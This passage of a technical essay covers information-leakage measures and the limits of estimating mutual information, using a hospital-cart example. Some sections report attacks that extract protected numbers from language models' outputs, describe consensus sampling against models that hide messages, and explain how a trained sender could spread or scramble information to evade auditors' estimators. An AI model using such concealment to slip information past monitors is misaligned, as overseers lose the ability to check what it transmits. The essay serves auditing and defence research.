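| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but their code is nearly twice as long. The rankings by code length also stayed the same when Voita and Titov changed the probe's size or random seed, while the rankings by accuracy sometimes reversed. Researchers still use the method on language models, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

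The average saving per label cannot exceed the mutual information between label and message. So in the cart example, if half the pictures show children, the saving of 0.6 bits per label is evidence that each message carries, on average, at least roughly 0.6 bits of information about whether a picture shows children.

The inequality does not work in the other direction. A linear probe on the two-bit cipher saves nothing, however many examples it is trained on, even though the message completely determines the target. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not find the information.

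### What an observer can guess

Security researchers start from a different worry. Someone sees a program's output, makes one guess at a secret, and may be right.

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two short programs that handle a secret whole number. Let the secret have 64 bits, with all values equally likely.

- Program A outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8. Otherwise it outputs 1.
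- Program B always outputs the last 9 bits of the secret.

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information between secret and output is just the entropy of the output. Program A outputs 1 with probability 7/8. Each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 appears with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ and contributes 64 × 2⁻⁶⁴ bits, for a total of 8 bits. The entropy is

(7/8) log₂(8/7) + 8 ≈ 8.17 bits.

Program B's output has an entropy of 9 bits, so program B leaks more by Shannon's measure. But an observer of program A learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of program B still has to guess 55 unknown bits, with about a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing correctly. An engineer who chose the program with the lower mutual information would therefore choose program A, whose secret is far easier to guess.

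Smith proposes to measure the chance of guessing directly. Before the message arrives, the best single guess succeeds with probability

V(secret) = largest p(s).

After message m, the best guess is the value of s with the largest p(s) p(m|s). Adding up over all messages gives

V(secret | message) = Σₘ maxₛ p(s) p(m|s).

The min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the message raises the chance of success:

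log₂ [V(secret | message) / V(secret)].

Program A raises the chance from 2⁻⁶⁴ to just over 1/8, so it leaks about 61 bits. Program B still leaks 9.

This leakage depends on p(s), the prior, which describes what the observer believes beforehand. Designers rarely know it, but they can calculate the worst case. No p(s) exceeds V(secret), so

V(secret | message) ≤ V(secret) × Σₘ maxₛ p(m|s).

Dividing by V(secret) and taking logarithms gives

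min-entropy leakage ≤ log₂ Σₘ maxₛ p(m|s) ≤ log₂ K.

The second step holds because each of the K terms in the sum is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If all secrets are equally likely, the first inequality becomes an equality, so the sum gives the exact maximum over priors.

The designer's count of symbols therefore also limits what an observer can guess. Seeing one of the cart's eight possible symbols multiplies the chance of naming the patient by at most 8. With 200 equally likely patients, the chance rises from 0.5% to at most 4%. After two symbols the limit is 32%, and after three it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

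For noisy channels, Shannon capacity understates the risk of an observer guessing the input. The cart's alarm link flips 10% of its bits and has a capacity of 0.53 bits. If both alarm values are equally likely, seeing the link's output raises an observer's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. This factor equals the sum of the largest likelihoods for each output, 0.9 + 0.9, and its base-2 logarithm gives a leakage of 0.85 bits.

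### When the observer wants to guess something else

An observer may not care about the secret that the designer had in mind. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore define maximal leakage. They consider every discrete quantity that the message can reveal only through the sender's input, and take the largest factor by which the message improves anybody's chance of guessing it. The definition covers infinitely many quantities, but the answer turns out to be the formula above:

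maximal leakage = log₂ Σₘ maxₛ p(m|s),

where s now ranges over the inputs that can occur.

The alarm link shows why the wider definition matters. If somebody stands ahead of the cart 5% of the time, an observer who guesses "nobody" is right 95% of the time. The link flips 10% of its bits, so "nobody" remains the best guess whatever the link outputs, and the min-entropy leakage is zero. Now suppose there are 20 equally likely scenes, somebody stands ahead of the cart in only one, and the observer wants to guess the scene. The chance of guessing correctly is 5% without the alarm and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 9% with it, which is again a factor of 1.8. Issa and colleagues' proof also splits likely inputs into smaller pieces until all the pieces are about equally likely.

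The formula for maximal leakage stays the same if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the message, needs only an approximate answer, or gets several guesses. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be many times larger. If the alarm link flipped 45% of its bits, the mutual information would be at most 0.007 bits, while the maximal leakage would be 0.138 bits.

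Even this measure averages over messages, so it can hide a rare message that leaks a lot. Suppose the cart's log is blank 99.9% of the time and otherwise names the patient, one of 100. The sum is 0.999 + 100 × 0.001 = 1.099, so the maximal leakage is only 0.14 bits. But when the log names the patient, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1% to 100%. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a pointwise version of maximal leakage that scores each message separately. This version would assign 6.64 bits to a message that names the patient.

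Local differential privacy is stricter still. It requires that, for every message and every pair of secrets,

p(m|s) ≤ e^ε p(m|s′).

For any fixed secret s′, every term in the sum of largest likelihoods is at most e^ε p(m|s′). The probabilities p(m|s′) add up to 1, so the sum is at most e^ε and the maximal leakage is at most ε nats. The converse fails for the mostly blank log, which has low maximal leakage but no finite ε, because a message with one patient's name never appears for another patient.

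*Beyond Epsilon* (2026) puts the two measures in one framework. The sum of largest likelihoods limits an observer's average gain, and e^ε limits the gain from even the most revealing message. For the alarm link, the two limits are factors of 1.8 and 9. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) uses the sum to compare how well private training methods prevent an attacker from reconstructing the data.

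### The reply for Shannon's measure

Shannon's measure adds up exactly over successive messages by the chain rule, the same identity that proves the data-processing inequality. Smith acknowledges that his measure has trouble with successive messages. Suppose a program answers one question about a four-digit PIN, either "is it 4071?" or "is it below 5000?". If all PINs are equally likely, each question leaks 1 bit by Smith's measure because it has two possible answers. But 13 well-chosen questions of the second kind narrow the PIN down to one or two candidates, while 13 of the first kind rule out only 13 candidates unless one happens to be right. By Shannon's measure, "is it 4071?" leaks about 0.0015 bits and "is it below 5000?" leaks 1 bit.

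The ranking of Smith's two programs also depends on his assumptions. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out that other distributions or numbers of guesses can reverse the order. If the secret is always odd, for example, program A always outputs 1 and leaks nothing, while program B still leaks 8 bits. This is a fair warning against ranking programs by one number, but min-entropy leakage still ranks the programs correctly in this case if the analyst uses the right prior.

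Mutual information also requires no assumptions about the receiver. The encrypted names in the hospital's log carry almost no usable information until somebody steals the private key or finds a faster way to break the cipher. Mutual information counts the names from the start, which seems right for a log that the hospital will keep for decades.

Finally, a small enough mutual information does limit guessing. If there are N possible secrets and the best guess is wrong with probability e, Fano's inequality states that

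H(secret | message) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For a PIN with 10,000 equally likely values and a leak of 0.01 bits, an observer's chance of success is at most 0.29%.

Pinsker's inequality works for any prior. It limits how far two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any event, using the divergence between them. Mutual information is itself a divergence, between the true joint distribution and the one under independence, where no guess beats V(secret). Therefore

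chance of success ≤ V(secret) + √(I/2), with I in nats.

A leak of 0.01 bits adds at most 5.9 percentage points to an observer's chance of guessing the secret. This bound is weaker than Fano's limit for the PIN, but it holds equally for secrets with only a few likely values.

Smith's supporters can answer that 0.29% is still 29 times the chance of a blind guess, and that the bounds become very loose for larger leaks. In Smith's example, a program reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret. A common simplified form of Fano's inequality guarantees only that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, but a guess actually succeeds about 7 times in a billion. No general bound based on mutual information can do much better, because it must also hold for programs like A.

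Each measure therefore suits a different question about the cart:

| What the hospital wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Can the planner we have now read the patient's identity from the message? | Usable information, with a family that includes the planner |
| How much do many messages reveal in total, to a reader of any ability? | Mutual information |
| How much more often will someone with one guess name the patient? | Min-entropy leakage |
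| What if we don't know what they want to guess, or what they already know? | Maximal leakage |
| Could a single rare message give a patient away? | Pointwise maximal leakage or local differential privacy |

A fixed list of eight symbols limits mutual information, min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage to 3 bits each per message. It does not settle the last question, because the network might send "stairs" for only one patient.

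### Guessing secrets from a language model's output

Recent experiments with language models measure guessing directly. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in a model's context, asked for unrelated text, and removed outputs that might reveal the PIN openly. They then calculated how likely the model was to write the remaining text given each of the 10,000 possible PINs. With about 20 outputs per PIN, the most likely candidate was correct for 24 of 50 PINs (48%), compared with 0.01% by chance.

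If 48% is the true rate and all PINs are equally likely, the outputs raise the chance of guessing a PIN correctly by a factor of 4,800. That is a min-entropy leakage of at least 12.2 bits, out of a possible 13.3. By Fano's inequality, the same success rate requires only 5.4 bits of mutual information. An auditor who measured 5.4 bits might conclude that most of the PIN was still safe.

A linear probe could also read the PIN's digits from the model's hidden states while the model was writing. A text filter that checks for the digits therefore misses information that a very simple receiver with access to the hidden states can use.

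An attacker can extract protected information from a model's text output without access to its weights. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight commercial models. Each model had instructions to protect a number, and all eight refused direct requests for it. An attacker could use answers to harmless requests to recover four-digit numbers exactly in 82% of cases from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never leaked above chance for numbers of four or more digits. These are the best results over many prompts and decoders, and the attacker has to know the length of the number.

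The choice of measure matters even within this experiment. For two-digit numbers, the best attack on Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time, yet when Fairoze and colleagues scored their decoders by logarithmic loss, the best score still left 2.06 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Both results can hold because a decoder can rank the right number first every time and still give it a modest probability. The success rate is the more relevant measure if the concern is that an observer will guess correctly.

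Maximal leakage can also serve as a design limit. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers a group of models, some of which may hide messages in their output. Its algorithm picks a model at random, draws a candidate answer from it, and checks how likely each model in the group is to produce that answer. It usually rejects answers that only a few models would give. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

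When the prompt is fixed, the mutual information between a hidden message and the answer is at most log₂(R + 1) bits. This bound does not carry over directly to varying prompts, because a safe answer may itself reveal something about the prompt. With maximal leakage as the measure instead, the answer provably leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits more than a safe model's answer would. For R = 4, this is 2.32 bits.

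In a small test of 30 prompts with three image sources, one of which hid a 67-bit number in every picture, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts at R = 1 but answered every prompt at R = 4. With long texts, the algorithm would often return nothing, because even harmless language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer. The limit applies to each prompt separately, and Kalai and colleagues warn that leakage can build up over repeated calls.

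## Whether mutual information can be estimated in high dimensions

An auditor who measures the information in a message usually has little more than recordings of inputs and messages. The estimates must therefore be trustworthy without knowledge of the underlying distribution. Such estimates exist for eight symbols and a few hundred patients. For 1,024 numbers computed from a camera picture, theory rules out the guarantees an auditor would most want, and experiments give mixed results.

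### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

Suppose a procedure takes N recorded pairs and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose also that it is distribution-free, meaning that its bound is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos prove that, with 50 or more pairs, such a procedure returns more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

at most 4% of the time. With 10,000 pairs this ceiling is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits, even if the message carries thousands of bits.

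The ceiling drops to ln N nats for procedures that promise a valid lower bound on the divergence between any two distributions. Critics work this way, since they only compare true pairs with shuffled ones. To prove it, let p be the distribution of true pairs and q the distribution of shuffled pairs, and consider the mixture

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Every pair is at least 1/N times as likely under q̃ as under p, so the divergence of p from q̃ is at most ln N. Yet with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, N samples from q̃ contain nothing from p and are distributed exactly like samples from q. The procedure has to be right about the mixture, so it can return more than ln N for at most 1% of sample sets from the mixture. Since at least a quarter of those sets are distributed like samples from q, the procedure can exceed ln N on samples from q at most 4% of the time, however large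 the true divergence is.

McAllester and Stratos prove this for a procedure that knows p exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for a procedure that has only samples from both distributions.

The looser ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 applies to every method, and its proof uses entropy. A discrete message carries no more information than its entropy, so any guaranteed lower bound on the information also holds for the entropy. If hardly any value repeats among N samples, the source may have infinitely many values or only some multiple of N². The samples look the same in both cases, so a guaranteed bound must allow for the smaller number.

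The two ceilings imply very different minimum numbers of pairs:

| Information to certify | Minimum for a critic | Minimum for any method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 84 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 86,000 |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 92 trillion |

Certifying 20 bits with a critic therefore takes about a million pairs. The last column gives only a lower bound, and the theorem does not show that any method reaches it.

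Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in their proof. The proof applies an inequality for bounded quantities to the critic's score f, but the formula averages e^f, which has a far wider range. If scores run from 0 to 20, e^f runs from 1 to about 485 million, and a few rare pairs can dominate the average.

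Some other measures of dependence largely avoid the ceiling, but they are less informative. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the theorem to a family of measures that replace the logarithm with other functions. How much the ceiling limits a measure depends on how large that measure can get when M inputs and M messages match one to one. Mutual information reaches ln M, which grows without limit as M increases. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, reaches only 1 − 1/M, and a modest sample can certify nearly all of it. But the distance is 0.875 for a 3-bit message and almost exactly 1 for a 40-bit one, so it barely distinguishes them.

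The ceiling does little harm to an auditor who is looking for leaks. A guaranteed 3 bits about the patient's name is reason enough to redesign the message, even if the true figure is 7. The ceiling matters more if the auditor wants the total. Ozair and colleagues point out that networks trained to raise these bounds tend to pick up a few objects in a scene and miss the others, because a few are enough to tell the true next video frame from a random one.

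### Upper bounds are harder

A safety claim such as "the message carries at most 3 bits" needs an upper bound. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, about a trillion, and the sender uses a secret permutation to give each input its own message. The message identifies the input completely, so it carries 40 bits. If the sender instead ignores the input and picks one of the same 2⁴⁰ messages at random, the message carries 0 bits.

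The auditor records 2¹⁵ = 32,768 pairs from each sender. The auditor can tell the senders apart only if an input or message repeats, because the secret table would then give the same match both times. The chance that any input repeats is about 2³⁰/2⁴¹, or 1 in 2,048, by the same birthday calculation that McAllester and Stratos use for entropy. Without a repeat, the two recordings have exactly the same distribution, so no statistical test or neural network can separate them.

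An estimator that gave the random sender an upper bound of 3 bits would therefore almost always give the permutation the same bound, which is 37 bits too low. To be valid for both senders, it has to give each a bound of 40 bits, which the designer could have found by counting the possible messages. With about two million pairs, two inputs would repeat on average, and their matching messages would show that the sender was using a table.

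Recordings can support a useful upper bound if the messages are predictable. McAllester and Stratos show that an upper bound on entropy is much easier to get than a lower one. The auditor fits a model q to some of the messages, then averages −log₂ q(m) over N fresh ones. In the long run this average cannot fall below the entropy. If no message costs more than F bits, then with probability 1 − δ the average is within

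F √[ln(2/δ) / 2N]

of its long-run value. In the corridor where half the messages are "clear path", F is about 4 bits, and 10,000 independent messages give a margin of 0.07 bits at 99% confidence. The auditor can then state that a message carries at most 2.47 bits about the pictures in that corridor, without assuming anything about the network. The drawback is that random content counts in full. A message of 16,384 random bits has an entropy of 16,384 bits, even if it reveals nothing.

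An auditor might settle for telling a message that carries nothing from one that carries at least ε nats. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, work out how many samples this takes when one side has d possible values and the other has k, with d at least as large as k. Up to logarithmic factors, the number is the smaller of

d^(3/4) k^(1/4) / ε and d^(2/3) k^(1/3) / ε^(4/3).

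For 200 patients, eight symbols and ε = 0.01, this is roughly 9,000 samples, ignoring constants. The hospital could record that many in 15 minutes, though it would need longer to see enough different patients. For 2⁴⁰ inputs and 2⁴⁰ messages, it is about a hundred trillion. Two million samples are enough to detect the permutation, but the test needs more because it must also detect much weaker relationships. Even if dependence is measured by total variation distance, *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the square root of d × k.

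### Accuracy when the answer is known

Requiring a guarantee for every distribution may be too strict. An estimator could be accurate on the data that real systems produce and fail only on contrived cases such as the permutation. Researchers check this using data whose mutual information is known.

McAllester and Stratos tested estimators on 128 correlated Gaussian pairs whose true mutual information was 106.3 nats in total. MINE gave 34.6 nats, NWJ gave 50.5, and InfoNCE gave 4.85, the maximum it can give with batches of 128. Estimating two entropies with density models and subtracting one from the other gave 104.2. An estimate without a guarantee can therefore far exceed ln N. But they used density models that suited the data and tuned every estimator against the true value, which an auditor would not have.

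The 2026 benchmark of Foresti and colleagues covers many more kinds of data. Half of it starts from simple distributions with a formula for the mutual information and distorts each variable with reversible functions, which leave the true value unchanged. The other half starts from real images and controls how they are paired. If two images share only their class, and there are ten equally common classes, the mutual information is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The researchers also paired handwritten digits by brightness, which lets them set the mutual information higher.

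No family of estimators was best in every setting. With a few dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods such as KSG outperformed critic-based methods and needed far less computation. Diffusion methods did best when there were many dimensions and the mutual information was high, although they tended to overestimate it when samples were scarce. All the methods did worse on data that a trained flow had distorted.

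The accuracy of the diffusion method MINDE can depend heavily on the form of the data. With 64 Gaussian pairs sharing 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats from 100,000 samples. The researchers then replaced each Gaussian number with its percentile. This transformation is reversible, so the pairs still share 128 nats, but the estimate fell to about 50. The researchers attribute the gap to the sharp edges of the new distribution, where the score MINDE must learn changes abruptly. An auditor with only the transformed data could not tell that the estimate missed more than half the information.

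The tests on images gave these errors, in nats, when the true value was 2.3:

| Estimator | Digits, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 features | CIFAR-10, 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Ran out of time | 0.00 | Ran out of time |
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Ran out of time | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.12 | Unstable |

The critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 photographs and were accurate only after another network had compressed each photograph into a short list of features. Compression helps when the auditor knows what information to look for. Here, the paired photographs share only their class, which features made for CIFAR-10 probably keep. When the leak is unknown, nobody knows which features to keep, so a low estimate may just mean that the compression discarded the leak.

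Newer estimators do better. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, introduce INFO-SEDD, which works directly on symbols and gradually masks them instead of adding noise. They tested it on 100,000 samples, next to several older methods. One was SMILE, the clipped version of MINE from Song and Ermon. The figures are in nats:

| True value | INFO-SEDD | MINDE | SMILE | MINE | NWJ |
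|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| 30 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 47.8 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

INFO-SEDD's estimates stayed close to the true value throughout. MINE's estimate fell as the true value rose, so an engineer using it to compare two designs could pick the one that leaks more information.

These researchers also describe a test for data whose true mutual information is unknown. They paired some summaries with their own articles and the rest with random articles. The mutual information should rise almost linearly with the share of correct pairs. An auditor could run the same test on the cart by shuffling a known share of the messages. INFO-SEDD passed, but SMILE's estimates were also nearly linear, even though they were far too low. The test can therefore expose a bad estimator, but passing it does not prove that the estimates are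 high enough.

Training a new estimator for each distribution works badly with little data. In *ALICE*, Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi (2026) instead train one network on many synthetic distributions, then give it samples from a new one without further training, so routine checks take much less computation. On 40 standard tasks with up to 100 dimensions in total, its average error was 0.092 nats from 1,000 samples and 0.060 from 10,000, compared with 0.353 and 0.065 for MINDE. ALICE doesn't solve the problem of the permutation, because it would receive the same samples from both senders.

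### Rounding, rare events and small noise

Foresti and colleagues' benchmark paper shows that rounding limits estimates even for a single Gaussian pair, a problem that more samples do not solve. When the pair's correlation ρ is close to 1, a tiny error in ρ has a large effect on the mutual information. If ρ is one millionth below 1, the pair shares 6.56 nats. Lowering ρ by another millionth reduces this to 6.21 nats, while raising it by a millionth makes the mutual information infinite. The researchers treat one millionth as roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, and their estimates leveled off near 6.56 nats.

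Rare events cause a different problem. The spare 100-bit field that the network fills for one picture in 1,000 carries 0.11 bits on average, nearly all of it from that one picture. If the auditor records 1,000 pictures, the field has a 37% chance of being empty in all of them. Even with the exact formula for each picture's contribution, the average over 1,000 pictures has a standard error of 0.11 bits, as large as the quantity itself. Foresti and colleagues built a test of this kind and found that estimators usually failed to learn the rare part and missed its information.

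Diffusion methods are also sensitive to small amounts of noise, because they train only on noisy data. If the pair's correlation ρ is a billionth below 1, the pair shares 10.0 nats. Adding noise with a variance of just 0.001 to both numbers cuts this to 3.1. A sender could exploit this gap by writing information into the last digits of its numbers, which a digital receiver reads without error. Starting from less noise narrows the gap but requires more samples. The designer can close the gap by permanently adding the same noise to the real message.

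### Few underlying dimensions

The strongest argument that mutual information can be estimated in high dimensions is that real dependence is usually simpler than the data. Two photographs of the same person differ in thousands of pixels, but what they share may be only a few features of the face. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that the number of samples needed depends on the number of these underlying features, not on the dimension of the data.

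By a rough calculation, a method that estimates mutual information directly from the raw data needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where A is the range of each variable, a is the size of the smallest details in its probability density, and K is the total number of dimensions. If A/a = 10, the method needs far more than 100 samples for two dimensions and far more than 10²⁰ for twenty.

Abdelaleem and colleagues use ordinary critics but surround them with checks:

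1. Split the recordings at random into γ equal parts, for each γ from 1 to 10.
2. Train a critic on each part and test it on held-out pairs after every pass through the data. When the held-out value peaks, take the value on the training pairs at that moment as the estimate.
3. Repeat with critics that summarise each side in more and more numbers, until the estimate stops rising.
4. Plot the estimates against γ. If they form a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which stands for unlimited data.
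5. Report the value at γ = 0 with an interval based on how much the parts disagree. If there is no straight line, report that the estimation failed.

Extrapolating to γ = 0 corrects the bias from having too little data. For example, if the whole set gives 2.9 bits, the halves average 2.7 and the quarters average 2.3, then each extra part lowers the estimate by 0.2 bits, and the line reaches 3.1 bits at γ = 0. Being able to report failure is just as valuable, since most estimators return a number even if they have learned nothing.

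In the main test, two sets of ten hidden numbers shared 4 bits of information, and two random networks turned the sets into 500 numbers each. The procedure recovered almost exactly 4 bits, with a sensible uncertainty interval, from just 256 pairs. It also did well on noisy 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, giving 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, against a true value of about 3.3.

The number of hidden dimensions made a large difference. The researchers kept the total at 4 bits and spread it over more of them:

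| Hidden dimensions per side | Information per dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 bits | About 4 bits from a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.04 bits | Only part of the 4 bits, even from about 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.008 bits | Far below 4 bits, even from about 100,000 samples |

Accuracy also depends on how much information there is to measure. At 8 bits, InfoNCE stopped at its limit of 7, and SMILE greatly overestimated the information when it had plenty of data. A new kind of critic fixed this by adding noise to its summaries and penalising the information they keep, much as a bottleneck does. The researchers report that it works up to about 10 bits. That range would include a patient's name but not the 45 bits per message that Alemi and colleagues measured in their ImageNet classifier.

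Abdelaleem and colleagues stress that their procedure never significantly overestimated the true value, and they treat modest underestimation as a minor concern. That priority is right for a scientist who wants to avoid reporting a relationship that doesn't exist, but underestimation is the dangerous error for an auditor who has to show that little information gets through, and the reported interval does not rule it out. They also warn that the estimates can form a straight line and still be wrong if the critic is too weak or its training is unstable.

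Assuming more structure can make estimation possible in higher dimensions. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimate how much the activity of up to 11,523 neurons in a mouse's brain reveals about which of 32 images the mouse is seeing. They assume that, once the image is fixed, each neuron fires independently of the others, so they need about 370,000 firing probabilities instead of one for every possible pattern of activity. By this estimate, 513 neurons were enough to get within 1% of the 5-bit maximum.

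The assumption is a reasonable starting point for neurons, although it failed to reproduce the strong correlations in a salamander's retina. It would be a poor starting point for a sender that might be hiding something. In the two-bit cipher from the last section, neither bit alone reveals anything about the secret, so a model that treats the two bits as independent would estimate that they carry 0 bits of information about it, though together they reveal it completely.

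### Senders that hide information

An ordinary vision network isn't trained to scramble its messages, so the patient information in them may well have few underlying dimensions. But a network could learn to encode information in ways the estimator misses if training rewarded low estimates, as the critic-based penalty in DyGRO-VLA does.

A sender could hide information by spreading it across 500 faint signals of 0.008 bits each. A receiver trained with the sender could learn to add them up, while the procedure of Abdelaleem and colleagues would detect only a fraction of the total. The sender could also scramble a single number. The dependence would then have one dimension on each side, but its details could be a millionth of the range, which would make (A/a)² a trillion. A low-dimensional relationship therefore also has to be smooth enough for a critic to learn.

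The built-in checks might not catch this. With the secret permutation and 32,768 pairs, the auditor gets the same data as it would from a sender that reveals nothing. The procedure would give the same result for both senders, most likely a flat line near zero with a narrow interval around it.

Proponents of measurement can answer that a sender and receiver also have to learn their code. Gradient descent is unlikely to find a random table with a trillion entries, and a critic may also be able to learn a code that a receiver can learn. This is plausible, but the sender and receiver train together on perhaps millions of examples and adjust to each other, whereas the auditor has only a fixed recording of their messages.

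An auditor can learn more with access to the sender itself. Given the same input twice, the permutation sender would produce the same message twice, which a random sender would almost never do. This test is less useful against a sender that mixes random padding into its messages, as with the encrypted patient names. If the auditor knows the sender's noise, they can also use the upper bounds that Poole and colleagues describe.

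Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could train a sender and receiver on a normal task, such as steering the cart, while also rewarding them for passing a random code of 0, 1, 8 or 40 bits inside the same messages and adding a penalty whenever a critic detected the code. The messages can't carry more bits about the code than its length, and the receiver's success at reading it shows how much arrives. Auditors without access to the receiver would then try to estimate how many bits had passed, using recordings of the codes and messages.

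None of the benchmarks above includes a sender trained in this way. The auditors should include some estimators that were not used in training, because a sender that learns to evade one critic may still be detected by another. They should also repeat the test with more recordings and with access to the sender's weights. If the auditors nearly always found the full number of bits or reported failure, measurement would deserve much more trust as evidence of safety. If they reported close to 0 bits with narrow intervals while the receiver was reading 40, a low estimate would be weak evidence about a sender with any incentive to hide information.

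## What measurements inside trained networks have shown

Inside a trained network, researchers have no known answer to check an estimate against, as they do with benchmarks, so a reported figure may depend more on the measurement method than on the network. Researchers have argued about this since 2017, mostly over whether ordinary training makes a network's layers discard information about their input. If it does, a designer might get a bottleneck between components without having to train one.

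### Fitting, then compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns of 12 bits each into two classes. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and the hidden neurons used the tanh function. To measure a layer, they sorted each neuron's output into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, then computed how much information the binned outputs carried about the input and about the label. They repeated this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights and training samples.

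Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network's layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. They called these phases fitting and compression. This loss of information was surprising because the training objective did not penalize information.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. Early on, most batches produce similar updates to the weights. After about 350 passes through the training data, the updates mostly differ from batch to batch, and the weights move randomly within the region where the training error stays low. They argued that this random movement erases details that the label doesn't depend on, and that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks don't overfit.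 In networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, compression also removed information about the label.

These networks are deterministic, so the true mutual information between input and layer almost always stays at 12 bits, as explained earlier. The measured drop must therefore be in some other quantity.

### The effect of the bins

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updating a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit, and measured information using 100 bins. The compression phase disappeared, and the measured information about the input only rose. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way, even with a different estimator.

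They explain the difference with a network so small that anybody can calculate the answer. Suppose the cart's danger score is tanh(wx), where x is a standard Gaussian input and w is a weight that grows during training. An analyst sorts the score into 30 equal bins:

| Weight w | Measured information about the input |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 1.15 bits |

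The true mutual information is infinite in every row. With a small weight, the scores are close to zero and fill only a few bins. At w = 1, they spread over all 30. With a large weight, nearly all of them are close to −1 or 1, in the two outermost bins, so the measured value approaches 1 bit. The measured value rises and then falls, as in the original experiment, even though the score has lost no information. With ReLU, half of the outputs keep spreading as the weight grows, so the measured value keeps rising.

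Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression. They trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes that randomness, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Compression did not go together with good performance on new data either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

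One of their experiments is more encouraging for a designer who wants a component to ignore something. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's information about the whole input rose during training, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs fell after an early rise. For the cart, this is a reason to measure information about the patient's identity directly, since the total can rise while that information falls.

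Even these figures depended on noise that Saxe and colleagues assumed only for the calculation, because the linear network itself was deterministic. They show that two linear networks can give identical outputs for every input and still have different information figures, because the same assumed noise hides more of one network's internal values than of the other's.

### Noise that belongs to the network

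Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring networks that run with noise. Their smallest example is a single tanh neuron with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and the input 3 has the other. Suppose all four are equally likely. At the start the weight is zero, so every input gives the same output apart from the noise, and the output carries no information about the input. As the weight grows, the four outputs move apart, and the information can rise to as much as 2 bits. Then tanh flattens out, and the outputs for the three inputs with the same label move back together. When the noise makes two of them indistinguishable, 1.5 bits remain. When it makes all three indistinguishable, 0.81 bits remain, which is the entropy of the label.

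Compression can be real, and it happens because the network gathers inputs of the same class into tight clusters. With more noise, the three outputs are never distinguishable, and the information only rises.

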